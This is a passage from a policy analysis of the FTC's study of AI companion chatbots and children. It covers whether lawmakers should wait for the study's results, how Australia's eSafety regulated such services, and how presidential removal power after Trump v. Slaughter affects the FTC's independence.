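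The main argument for waiting is that legislators who don't understand a problem may fix the wrong thing. Ambrose thinks they are copying failed ideas from social media, and warns that companies will face differing state laws that still don't protect children. A ban could also hurt any lonely teenagers who find comfort in companions, and nobody yet knows how many do.

Ambrose wants legislators to act in the meantime, but prefers measures that rely on parents. One is a "child flag", a setting that a parent could switch on once on a child's phone to tell every app that the user is a child. Ambrose also supports better parental controls and rules for conversations about suicide, but opposes age checks for all users, compulsory time limits and a ban for all minors.

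The FTC's study could test several of these preferences, and some of the results might not support Ambrose's position. If the companies' figures showed that almost nobody used their parental controls, a law that relied on those controls would protect few children. If a company's experiment found that a one-hour limit led users to send fewer distressed messages, time limits would be harder to reject.

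The main argument for acting before the study is finished is that waiting takes too long. If the FTC published its report in mid-2027 and then took two years to write a rule, a child who was 13 when the study began would be nearly 17 before the rule was ready. The report also may not settle whether heavy use causes harm, which is the hardest question, because company records rarely show this. And some duties, such as not letting a chatbot encourage a child to commit suicide, do not depend on how common the problem is.

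Early laws can also produce evidence. California's yearly reports on crisis referrals start in July 2027, perhaps around the time the FTC publishes. The patchwork that worries Ambrose could help researchers. If one state banned companions for minors and a similar state next door required only crisis referrals, researchers could compare what happened to teenagers in each. This would work only if companies treated the two states differently, but many would probably apply the stricter rule everywhere to save trouble.

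Legislators deciding whether to wait for the FTC's study would do best to consider what happens if they are wrong. An unnecessary crisis referral takes a user a few seconds, so a law requiring referrals need not wait. A ban on companions for everyone under 18 would affect millions of people and be much harder to undo once companies had deleted their accounts, so another year of waiting could be worthwhile if the study will actually report on what teenagers gain and lose.

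### Australia asked and regulated at once

In Australia, eSafety registered its new codes on age-restricted material, including the parts that cover AI companions, on 9 September 2025. It sent its transparency notices five weeks later, so the companies' answers cannot have shaped the codes, which took effect in March 2026.

The notices also gave eSafety a record of what the four services did before the codes applied, and it could ask the same questions about a later period. If Nomi had since gone from filtering self-harm prompts on half its models to all of them, the codes would be a likely reason, though publicity from the first report might be another.

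eSafety also learned from the answers where to look first. Once the codes were in force, a service with no output filters might be breaking a binding rule. The FTC has no equivalent codes, so if its study finds that a company has no filters, the agency will still have to show that the lack of filters was unfair or deceptive.

A drawback of the Australian approach is that officials had to decide what the codes should cover before they had information from inside the companies. The codes concentrate on harmful material and do much less to protect a child who spends five hours a day in innocent conversation with a chatbot.

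### Who chooses what the FTC studies?

The commissioners vote on each study, but the president now has far more power over the commissioners. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump instead told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

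Slaughter sued, and lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court on 29 June 2026. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes rules, judges cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to fire its commissioners at will. Chief Justice Roberts argued that this makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame. The three dissenters thought the decision upset more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

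A president can now threaten to fire FTC commissioners, or replace them, if they disagree with the president about whether to conduct a study, publish a report or use its contents in a lawsuit. The FTC already presents itself as part of the president's team. In its April 2026 testimony, it called itself "the Trump-Vance FTC" and said it was often "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities.

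There is no public evidence that the White House has interfered with the companion study, and protecting children from chatbots is popular in both parties. At the April hearing, Ferguson denied that White House officials had asked the FTC to take up or drop particular cases. He said he had discussed policy questions with White House advisers but would not comment on any conversations with Trump.

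The investigation of AI companies also raises doubts because Ferguson co-chairs the president's new task force on AI, so he helps set the administration's policy on the companies he is investigating. Anthropic had warned potential investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi suggests that the demands for its executives' testimony appear to confirm this. That seems premature, since OpenAI also received a demand for documents and people at other companies must testify too.

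The loss of minority-party commissioners may affect the companion study more than direct orders from the White House. By April 2026, only Ferguson and Meador, both Republicans, remained on the five-seat commission. When Ferguson was in the minority, he published a dissent explaining why he thought the surveillance pricing findings were not ready. If the FTC now delayed the companion report or removed its most awkward findings, there would be no Democratic commissioner to tell the public.

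Congress still has some ways to protect the FTC's studies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners, or more than a simple majority vote, before an agency acts. Neither would help much while one party holds every filled seat, and both could stop the FTC from acting. A deadline for publishing the results of each study might work better, because a president could not get around it by appointing friendlier commissioners.

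Congress might also be able to move the studies to a separate body that could not write rules or sue, and that body might keep its independence from the president. The Court accepted that independent bodies can be created to help with Congress's own work, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". In 1935 the Court had treated the FTC's reports to Congress as help of this kind.

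It is much less clear whether such a body could force a company to answer. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", and an order to hand over internal records may well count. Without the power to compel answers, an independent body would have to rely on information that chatbot companies chose to share.
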